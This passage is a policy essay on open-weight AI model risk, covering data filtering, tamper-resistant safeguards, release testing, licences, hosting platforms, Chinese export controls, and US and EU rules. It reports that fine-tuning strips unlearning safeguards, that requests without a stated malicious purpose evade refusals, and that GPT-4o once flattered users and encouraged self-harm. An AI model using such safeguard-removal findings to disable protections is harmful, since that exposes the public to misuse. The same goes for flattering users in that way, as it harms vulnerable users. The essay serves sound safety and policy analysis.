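Governments also adopt these models, and a ministry that builds a public service on Llama or Qwen is responsible for citizens who never chose that model. It can't pass the whole responsibility to Meta or Alibaba, especially if it failed to keep a copy or never tested the compressed version it uses. Similarly, a South Korean bank that hadn't installed its updates would share the blame for a theft even if a developer had also been careless.

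Researchers have the weakest individual duties because a single paper rarely makes a model the default. Those who write textbooks, design benchmarks or review papers have more influence. A reviewer who demands results on the newest Qwen model helps decide what other researchers must use, and should have a scientific reason for asking.

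## What developers and model hosts do before and after release

A developer has most of its influence over an open-weight model before release. It can choose the training data, try to build in lasting safeguards, test for dangerous abilities and decide who gets the model first. After release, it can do little except rely on the licence and the hosting sites' rules, and hope that users move to a newer version.

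### Filtering the training data

Users can train a model to stop refusing requests, but if it never learned something, they have to teach it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from a model's pretraining data. The model was over ten times as resistant to learning the material later as models that researchers had tried to fix after training. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, but it also removed many harmless documents. (O'Brien led the experiment.)

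The filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when someone gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or general habits such as refusing harmful requests. A form of filtering that OpenAI tested on GPT-OSS was ineffective.

Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out of training data than biology, because programmers need much of the same knowledge to find and repair flaws. Removing it would probably make the model a worse programming assistant. Pretraining filters also don't cover skills that a model gains in later training. Z.ai states in the model card for GLM-5.3, the description published with the weights, that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and owes all its gains to later training. Those gains include much stronger hacking skills.

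### Safeguards that resist retraining

Other researchers try to make a finished model's safeguards hard to remove. One approach, unlearning, aims to erase dangerous knowledge. To test it, researchers fine-tune the model on harmful material and count the steps, or small adjustments to the weights, before the safeguard fails. Papers that introduce such methods often report resistance to thousands of harmful training examples. But Casper and colleagues report that even the best of these safeguards last only several hundred steps when other teams attack them.

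*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples could defeat leading unlearning methods. This suggests that the methods had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

Inconsistent testing makes the claims hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", in which each paper uses its own attacks and measures of success. It offers a shared set of tests covering both hostile and harmless fine-tuning.

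Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can still make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. A university team that adapts Qwen or Llama to a local language may therefore publish a less safe model without meaning to.

Even a model that resists thousands of training steps might not stop a determined attacker. Casper and colleagues point out that this much training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Suitable training data could be harder to get than computing power, but it is unclear how much that would hinder an attacker.

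Encryption could in theory let people use a model without letting them alter it. The most relevant kind currently works for models with tens of millions of weights, while GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. For now, developers should assume that a capable attacker can remove any safeguard they put in the model file.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-OSS

Before releasing GPT-OSS in 2025, OpenAI trained private versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, then measured how dangerous they had become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares these versions with other open models and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions the tests were meant to answer.

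| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Could hostile training bring the model up to OpenAI's "High" danger level in biology and chemistry, or in hacking? | No. The retrained versions did worse than o3, which was itself below that level |
| Would the release make open models much more capable in biology? | No. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well |

OpenAI published the weights after an internal safety group reviewed the first result. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions without safeguards have since appeared. The tests were based on the assumption that someone would remove the safeguards, so these versions don't contradict them.

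The first finding is stronger because OpenAI used advanced training methods that few attackers could match at the time. But the weights will remain available as those methods spread and improve, so the result may not hold forever. The second finding concerns marginal risk, so it depends on which other models were available in August 2025.

OpenAI also set the danger level, ran the tests and made the decision itself. Özcan and colleagues object to this lack of outside oversight. Still, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

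### What other developers publish

Casper and colleagues searched the documentation of ten popular language models from 2025 for five kinds of safeguard. They found no mention of staged release, ways to trace copies, or training models to resist tampering. The table shows the results for the other two safeguards.

| Developer and model | Safer training data | Tests after hostile retraining |
|---|---|---|
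| IBM (Granite 3.3) | A section | No mention |
| OpenAI (GPT-OSS) | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nvidia (Nemotron Nano), Microsoft (Phi-4) | A paragraph each | No mention |
| Google (Gemma 3), Alibaba (Qwen3) | One to three sentences each | No mention |
| DeepSeek (R1), Z.ai (GLM-4.5), LG (EXAONE Deep), GSAI-ML (LLaDA) | No mention | No mention |

All five American developers discussed safer data, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and the South Korean company LG did not. Apart from OpenAI's paper, the gap between the countries is a few paragraphs. But the table shows only how much developers wrote. A long section can describe a weak safeguard, and a company may do work it doesn't report.

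Casper and colleagues also looked at six image and video models, chosen because people often use them to make deepfakes. Only the reports from Alibaba and the German company Black Forest Labs mentioned safer training data. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have also published separate models that screen requests or answers for harmful content. Anyone who runs the main model can switch these off, but honest developers can use them instead of building their own.

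Z.ai's documentation for its 2026 models is uneven. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the company published no results on the model's hacking ability, its safeguards or its resistance to hidden instructions. In CAISI's own tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tasks that asked for an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. A high refusal score can therefore be a poor guide to how a model responds to a more careful attacker.

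Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on three hacking tests, which helps defenders judge the danger. But the model card has no results on refusals or on what the model can do after someone retrains it for harmful use.

The most useful safety evidence on Moonshot's Kimi K3 comes from the British and American institutes that tested its hacking ability before Moonshot released the weights. Their tests don't show what Moonshot itself had checked.

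The comparison for DeepSeek and Alibaba uses 2025 models. Özcan and colleagues write that within weeks of GPT-OSS's release, both companies released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. DeepSeek did address safety in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, eight months after it released the weights. Tse and colleagues cite that paper's warning that stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model's safeguards fail.

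Independent researchers could fill some of these gaps. But Casper and colleagues report that some large developers offer no consistent legal protection for people who test safeguards in good faith, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

### Chinese commitments and the Shanghai framework

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed voluntary safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised, among other things, to have teams try to make their models misbehave and to be more open about their models' abilities and limitations.

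There is little public evidence that they have kept these promises. DeepSeek released R1 a month later with documentation that mentioned none of the five safeguards. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 eighteen months later without safeguard results. The companies may well have tested their models privately, so these omissions don't show that they broke the first promise, but the omissions are harder to reconcile with the second.

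The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, have written a more detailed framework. Its second version, from July 2026, defines "red lines", which are outcomes that no release should allow, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. They cover areas such as hacking, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI. A model then falls into one of three zones:

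- Green models can go out with ordinary precautions.
- Yellow models need stronger safeguards and tighter control over who uses them.
- Red models need extraordinary measures, such as a halt to development or release.

Most of the yellow-zone measures depend on a closed service that can check users' identities and block requests. Concordia AI and Z.ai therefore published the companion framework for open weights, by Tse and colleagues, in November 2026. It recommends treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the developer can't step in later. How much lower is a judgement that depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after retraining, and how well society could cope.

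According to the framework, developers also need to test a model after hostile retraining before they release it openly. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 reports no such test, but the card came out before the framework, so the next large GLM release will be a fairer check of whether the company follows its own advice.

### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Z.ai tried a staged release with GLM-5.3. In the two weeks before publishing the weights, it gave selected security partners access in controlled settings and strengthened the safeguards. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed releasing weights for safety reasons.

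The model card attributes the problem to hacking skills that "developed faster than we expected". But Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, so only the extent of those skills can have been a surprise.

In simulated tests at Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass the stronger safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai itself acknowledged that it couldn't control how people would use or modify the model after release.

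The delay probably helped most by giving the security partners a head start. Two weeks is enough to fix some serious flaws but rarely enough for every user to install the updates. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organisations register before using the models that are best at hacking.

Tse and colleagues present the GLM-5.3 release as an example of staged access. Three of them work for Z.ai, so their assessment isn't independent. The delay inconvenienced researchers very little, though, because they waited only 14 days for a file they can keep permanently.

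### Use restrictions and gated downloads

Some developers ban harmful uses in the licence. Longpre and colleagues found that models with such a policy accounted for 14.5% of downloads of the most popular models in 2023 and 9.7% in 2025. Meta's experience with ChatBIT shows that a ban can do little once the weights are public. Restrictions also get lost when people upload modified models without the original terms.

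GLM-5.3's licence has almost no terms meant to prevent misuse. It follows the MIT License almost word for word and adds one condition, for businesses that sell access to the model, according to Noze's *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026). That condition protects Z.ai's revenue. A ban on hacking would probably have made little difference, given how poorly bans have worked elsewhere, but it could have given hosting companies a clearer reason to cut off an abusive customer.

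A developer can also gate a model, so that people have to accept conditions or share their contact details before downloading it. Gated models made up about 1.5% of downloads of the most popular models in 2023, 4.4% in 2024 and 3.6% in 2025. The developer can see who requested a gated model but not who has a copy now. Meta individually approved researchers for access to the first Llama in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download.

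### What hosts check

Hugging Face and ModelScope could act where developers can't, because they see every upload and can remove files. Hugging Face has content rules, but Casper and colleagues, one of whom works there, report that such hosts struggle to find and remove all the models that break their rules.

Hugging Face requires little documentation. In 2025, models with no documented licence accounted for 31.2% of downloads of its most popular models, compared with 17.3% in 2022 and earlier. Disclosure of training data has also fallen sharply. The site could improve disclosure by requiring a short statement about training data, without forcing anyone to publish the data.

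Alibaba, which develops Qwen, also runs ModelScope and so sets the rules for rival developers' uploads there. China's cybersecurity standards committee has called on developers and open-source communities to agree on rules for disclosing risks and naming prohibited uses, which suggests that existing rules are inadequate.

Automated scans can catch some problems. Özcan and colleagues report in *Beyond the Binary* that a commercial scanner connected to Hugging Face has found vulnerabilities in thousands of models. The scanner looks for malicious files and backdoors, which are a different problem from models that can give users too much help with hacking.

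Hugging Face also hosts thousands of models that users have altered so that they no longer refuse requests. A simple blanket ban could also cover Perplexity's uncensored version of R1. A host therefore has to judge what each altered model does, and testing thousands of them takes a lot of computing power.

Hosts also have difficulty tracing where a model came from if the uploader doesn't say. Tracing every model on Hugging Face from the weights alone would take millions of comparisons. Developers can hide a watermark in a model, but ordinary changes such as compression or fine-tuning can make current watermarks undetectable.

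### Fixing a model after release

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do the same with the open-weight GPT-OSS, because users have their own copies and would have to choose to replace them.

Old copies of a released model remain available, which lets researchers repeat past experiments but also keeps faulty versions in use. These copies can also create risks for newer closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

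A developer can still publish a corrected version, explain what was wrong and ask hosts to label the old one. This should reach most careful users, but it won't stop anyone who prefers the faulty model from using it.

### Is tiered release still open?

*Beyond the Binary*, written in July 2025 and posted more widely in February 2026, proposes that a model's openness depend on its demonstrated safety. Most models would stay freely available. A model that crossed a danger threshold but was valuable to science would go only to verified researchers, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Others could run experiments with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without getting the model file.

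Critics can reply that this gives up what makes open weights useful, which is that people can use the model without asking permission and can't have it taken away. How far that is true depends on the type of access.

| Type of access | Can researchers change the weights? | Can they keep the model? | Can the developer stop misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Only as far as the host's tools allow | No | Yes |
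| Download for verified users | Yes | Yes, unless the terms require deletion | Partly, until someone leaks the file |
| Short delay, then full release | Yes, after the delay | Yes | Only during the delay |
| Immediate full release | Yes | Yes | No |

The critics are right about sandboxes, which leave researchers nearly as dependent on the provider as a closed service does. Their case against verified downloads is weaker, and they have almost none against a delay of a few weeks.

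The proposal would also affect few of the models that researchers use today. Tse and colleagues recommend only light checks for models well below the leading edge, and most university teams work with models small enough to train on a few GPUs. The proposal could affect more of their work as small models become more capable. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

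Verification could also be unfair. A professor at a famous university would probably get access quickly, while the doctoral student in Nairobi might not. If American and Chinese companies each vetted their own applicants, laboratories in other countries could lose access because of a political dispute. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that national AI safety institutes develop the danger thresholds together, which would make the standards more consistent but wouldn't settle who checks the applicants.

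Tiers also depend on competitors cooperating. If one company restricts a model and another publishes an equally capable one the next month, defenders gain a month and the first company loses users. Short delays are the easiest form of restraint for a company to adopt alone, and the GLM-5.3 release shows that at least one Chinese developer is willing to try them.

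## How governments have responded

Governments can do little about copies of a model that people already have, so most of their measures apply to developers before release or to users afterwards. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on its largest models but promised automatic licences for open-source releases. The United States leaves developers free to publish weights, and its officials now worry more about American companies that run Chinese models. The European Union regulates any developer that offers a model there but partially exempts open models.

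### China's draft export list

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies can't export, plus a much longer list of technologies that they can export only under restrictions. When China added battery technologies in July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, took this as a sign that the country was confident of leading the world in them. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI.

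Under the draft, a Chinese developer needs a licence to export a model that meets any of three conditions, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) takes from the draft's annex:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- The model has at least two trillion weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on major public tests at the time of export.

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is large enough to meet the second condition. The first is harder to reach. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

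6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a thirtieth of the limit, and most models that university teams can afford to train are further below it. The third condition depends on competitors, so a model that needs a licence in October might not need one in December if enough better models have come out.

Small models aren't always exempt. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, explains that companies couldn't export models of any size trained on what China classifies as core data, and would need a licence for those trained on "important data", a less sensitive class.

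In a published interview, China's commerce ministry (2026) set out how the draft would treat different ways of taking a restricted model abroad.

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other programs) | No licence needed |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | No licence needed |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
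| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

The draft excludes technology that is already public, so it doesn't affect the Qwen and DeepSeek models that researchers have downloaded.

The draft rules make more sense as an attempt to keep open releases going while the government learns who is exporting what than as an attempt to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands. A company needs an ordinary licence to install a model for one bank in Singapore, but with an automatic licence it can give the same model to everybody, including that bank.

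The biggest uncertainty concerns hacking. The draft would ban the export of AI-driven techniques for generating and altering malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted techniques for finding vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published before the draft, is good at finding vulnerabilities and can write working attacks. Licences are available only for restricted technologies, so Z.ai couldn't publish a later GLM model if officials decided it contained a banned technology. The ministry hasn't said which models the list would cover.

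### Registration and the end of the consultation

One part of the plan took effect immediately. Since 16 October, Chinese companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. This includes transfers already under way. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and registering doesn't involve getting a licence.

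On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then made open releases and licensed models overseas. The next day, MiniMax confirmed this for some of its models in a statement to the Hong Kong stock exchange, according to Token Runner. So at least two companies completed the process within a week. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the new rules haven't stopped very large releases.

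The consultation closed on 15 November. English-language news outlets had reported no final catalogue by early December, and the registration duty lasts until one takes effect.

*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) concludes that Beijing cares more about controlling how its technology spreads than about keeping it at home. That fits the evidence so far, but officials could apply the final rules differently from how the ministry describes them. Once every large release needs a licence, they can delay a release by granting licences less automatically. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne, repeats the agency's July report that the authorities had discussed a further step, restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

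As Webster noted in August, the government could already stop releases without a new list. The catalogue adds a routine procedure and published criteria, which should make a refusal easier for foreign researchers to predict.

### American policy since 2024

American officials have considered restricting open weights several times and have so far decided against it. In July 2024 the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, reported to President Biden that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

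The Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 followed that advice. It limited exports of advanced chips and required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure that China's draft now uses. It exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, since withholding them would achieve little. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

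The administration's AI Action Plan, released that July, encouraged open-source and open-weight models, partly for their value to academic research, and left the decision to publish with each developer. It also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions.

The strictest American action affected closed models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide. The department had withdrawn the order by 6 July, according to a Shenzhen government trade bulletin (2026).

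The two governments therefore restrict nearly opposite things. China's draft rules would require a licence, though an automatic one, to release the weights of large models, and would not restrict online services. In June the United States imposed a licence requirement on an online service but left published weights unrestricted. A researcher in Nairobi who used Fable lost access overnight, but neither country's rules affect a model already on that researcher's computer.

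Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the US government could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property by distilling American models, but it has not yet done so. Z.ai is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans can export to the company but doesn't stop them from downloading its GLM-5.3 model. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026).

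### The House report

The United States also uses models released abroad, and this side of its policy is changing faster. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a nonbinding joint advisory, which two House committees then used in an investigation of American companies that run Chinese models.

The committees started their investigation in April by questioning Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The House Select Committee on China announced the results on 20 November in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

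The report has 12 recommendations, in five groups. The two chairmen want the government to:

- support an American open-weight programme
- find out which models are running where
- share information about threats and strengthen defences
- punish developers who copy American models illicitly
- set lasting rules with allies

Two of the proposals would directly affect users of Chinese models. One is an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product. The other is a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure.

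Under the ban, a university laboratory that analyses data for a federal agency under contract might have to replace Qwen, even if it runs the model on its own computers. Most American academic research relies on grants rather than contracts, so the ban's effect on science would depend on whether Congress extended it to grants. It would affect researchers in other countries mainly if they worked for American contractors.

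The bill of materials would be useful even to people who see no special danger in Chinese models, because companies can rename a derivative and leave customers with no easy way to know which base model they depend on. But the list would need to include more than a model's country of origin, since Nvidia's compressed GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's largest distilled R1 both combine American and Chinese work. Under a rule based only on whether a product contains "Chinese AI", companies would not know how to classify either model.

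The committees also found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. This finding is too sweeping, because OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super spread very quickly among developers, and Meta has returned to open releases since the investigation began. The committees' claim that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track is better supported, because download counts don't show which models a company runs.

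### A disclosure rule

The Treasury Department and the White House science office have discussed a milder measure. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report published two days before the committees' findings, says companies such as Airbnb would have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people described the plan to Reuters, but it was unclear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule.

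Officials hope that publicity will discourage companies from using Chinese models, without the need for a ban that might anger business or Beijing. That could work on a company with a well-known brand. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service agent, but it told Reuters that its AI runs overwhelmingly on American models and that it uses the few Chinese ones only through American providers.

The same notice could mislead customers about the risk. Many would probably think their data goes to China, which isn't true when an American company runs the weights itself. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, replies that some risks remain even then. He has a point, because a model can write insecure code on any server, but customers can't tell whether the company tested for that from a notice that gives only the model's country.

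If the government followed the same standard, it would have to disclose its own use. Reuters reported in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, the Act has required these companies to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

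Open models are exempt from the first two. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that limit commercial use or the number of users. GPT-OSS, with its Apache licence, should therefore qualify. Llama 4 and Kimi K3 probably don't, because their licences require some companies to negotiate separately.

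The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents, even if the weights are free. By the calculation above, DeepSeek V3 used about a third of that amount. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest Llama 3.1 model, almost four times the threshold.

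People who adapt a model can also become responsible for it, but the threshold in the guidelines is high. As a rule of thumb, someone counts as a new provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on about 36 trillion tokens, which took around 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A university that fine-tunes it on a billion tokens uses about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/12,000 of the threshold.

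Of these measures, the training-data summary comes closest to the disclosure researchers need, but it probably wouldn't have settled the dispute over Qwen's mathematics scores. Under the Commission's template, developers list large datasets and the main websites they copied, so a summary could show that Alibaba used a public code repository without showing whether the MATH-500 problems were in it. Developers also have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1.

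Enforcement is another weak point. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But an open-model developer outside the EU doesn't have to appoint a representative there unless the model carries systemic risk. If a small Chinese or American laboratory ignores the rules, the Commission may have nobody in Europe to deal with.

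### What can reach a published model

| Measure | Who is bound | When it acts | Effect on weights already published |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's draft catalogue and registration | Chinese exporters | Before a transfer abroad | None |
| US diffusion rule (rescinded) | Exporters of closed weights | Before a transfer abroad | None |
| EU AI Act | Developers offering models in the EU | At release and while the model is on offer | The Commission can order a withdrawal, but users keep their copies |
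| US joint advisory | Nobody | While people use a model | Some users may stop |
| Proposed federal contract ban | Contractors and some infrastructure operators | While people use a model | They would have to stop using it for that work |
| Disclosure rule under discussion | American companies | While people use a model | They could continue but would have to say so |

Rules for developers can make future models safer or prevent their release, but only rules for users and hosts can do much about models that are already out. That explains why Washington's attention has moved to users such as Airbnb and DoorDash. American officials can't control what Alibaba publishes, but they can tell government contractors which models to run.

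Rules for users work best on people who already obey the law. A federal contractor would replace Qwen if a rule required it, but the person who attacked South Korea's banks would have ignored the rule. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Computing power seems the most promising chokepoint for models as large as Kimi K3, but much less promising for models that fit on a laptop.

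### The argument over restrictions

More than 250 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026). They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

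The signatories include Google, OpenAI and Meta, which all keep their strongest models closed. Anthropic did not sign. Many signatories have a direct commercial interest. Nvidia sells AI processors, hosting companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to open models, and Microsoft and DigitalOcean have negotiated with Moonshot over Kimi K3. DoorDash signed three months after the House committees wrote to it. This doesn't make the arguments wrong, but it makes the length of the list less impressive.

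Nobody can yet read a model's weights the way programmers read code, line by line. This weakens the signatories' argument that outsiders can find and fix flaws in open models as they do in open-source software. Outsiders do find some problems by testing. CrowdStrike, also a signatory, found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code. But they can't be sure that testing will reveal a hidden flaw.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee base their case for restriction on the history of Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned about the two companies' network equipment, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees' chairmen expect AI models to follow the same course and be harder to remove, because companies can copy and rename them. They quote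 researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says in Smalley's article that companies and utilities will always ignore security to get a lower price, and that China knows this well.

The Huawei comparison fairly describes how dependence builds up, and the newer licences from Moonshot and Alibaba support the warning that terms can change. The comparison is a weaker guide to the danger, because a telephone network relies on its supplier for repairs and updates, which give the supplier continuing access. A downloaded model needs no connection to its developer. It is also usually easier to replace, at least for a laboratory that can change one name in a settings file, though the committees say replacement can take companies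 months.

The two sides are closer than the tone of the House report suggests. The industry letter never mentions China, and most of its proposals would fit into the American open-weight programme that the committees recommend. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans are pressing President Trump to support low-cost American models. The two sides disagree mainly over whether to keep Chinese models out in the meantime.

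A narrow exclusion seems justified for the most sensitive systems, such as software that controls a power grid, where a hidden flaw could do great damage and testing can't rule one out. By that reasoning, the agency in charge should also demand evidence about an American or French model, since its developers can make mistakes or hide them. A broader ban would be hard to justify on current evidence. It would deprive researchers and small companies of useful models without stopping criminals who already have them.

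### International steps

In September 2026, China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents, according to AsiaOne. They have also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

If Z.ai's testers found that a new open-weight model could break into widely used software, Beijing could use the incident channel to warn Washington before its release, giving American companies time to install updates. But the channel connects only China and the United States, so South Korea, whose banks suffered the best-documented attack involving these models, would depend on one of them to pass on the warning.

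China is also building its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi Jinping launched in July. The commerce ministry promises easier technology exports between members when they work together on training, shared technology or common rules. This promise treats countries differently, as does the American diffusion rule that Yuyuan Tantian criticises on those grounds, though the Chinese version is milder. If Beijing ever made its licences less automatic, receiving states might be able to secure access by joining the organisation.

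On 30 November the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law.

The G20 is a good place to pursue the compact, because its members include the main sources of open-weight models, among them China, the United States, South Korea and the EU, and several countries that depend on them. The parts of the compact most relevant to open weights are disclosure and independent checks, as long as both happen before publication. But the compact is only a proposal, and the G20 has no power to enforce it. Most countries are also not members in their own right, including Kenya,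 which takes part only through the African Union.
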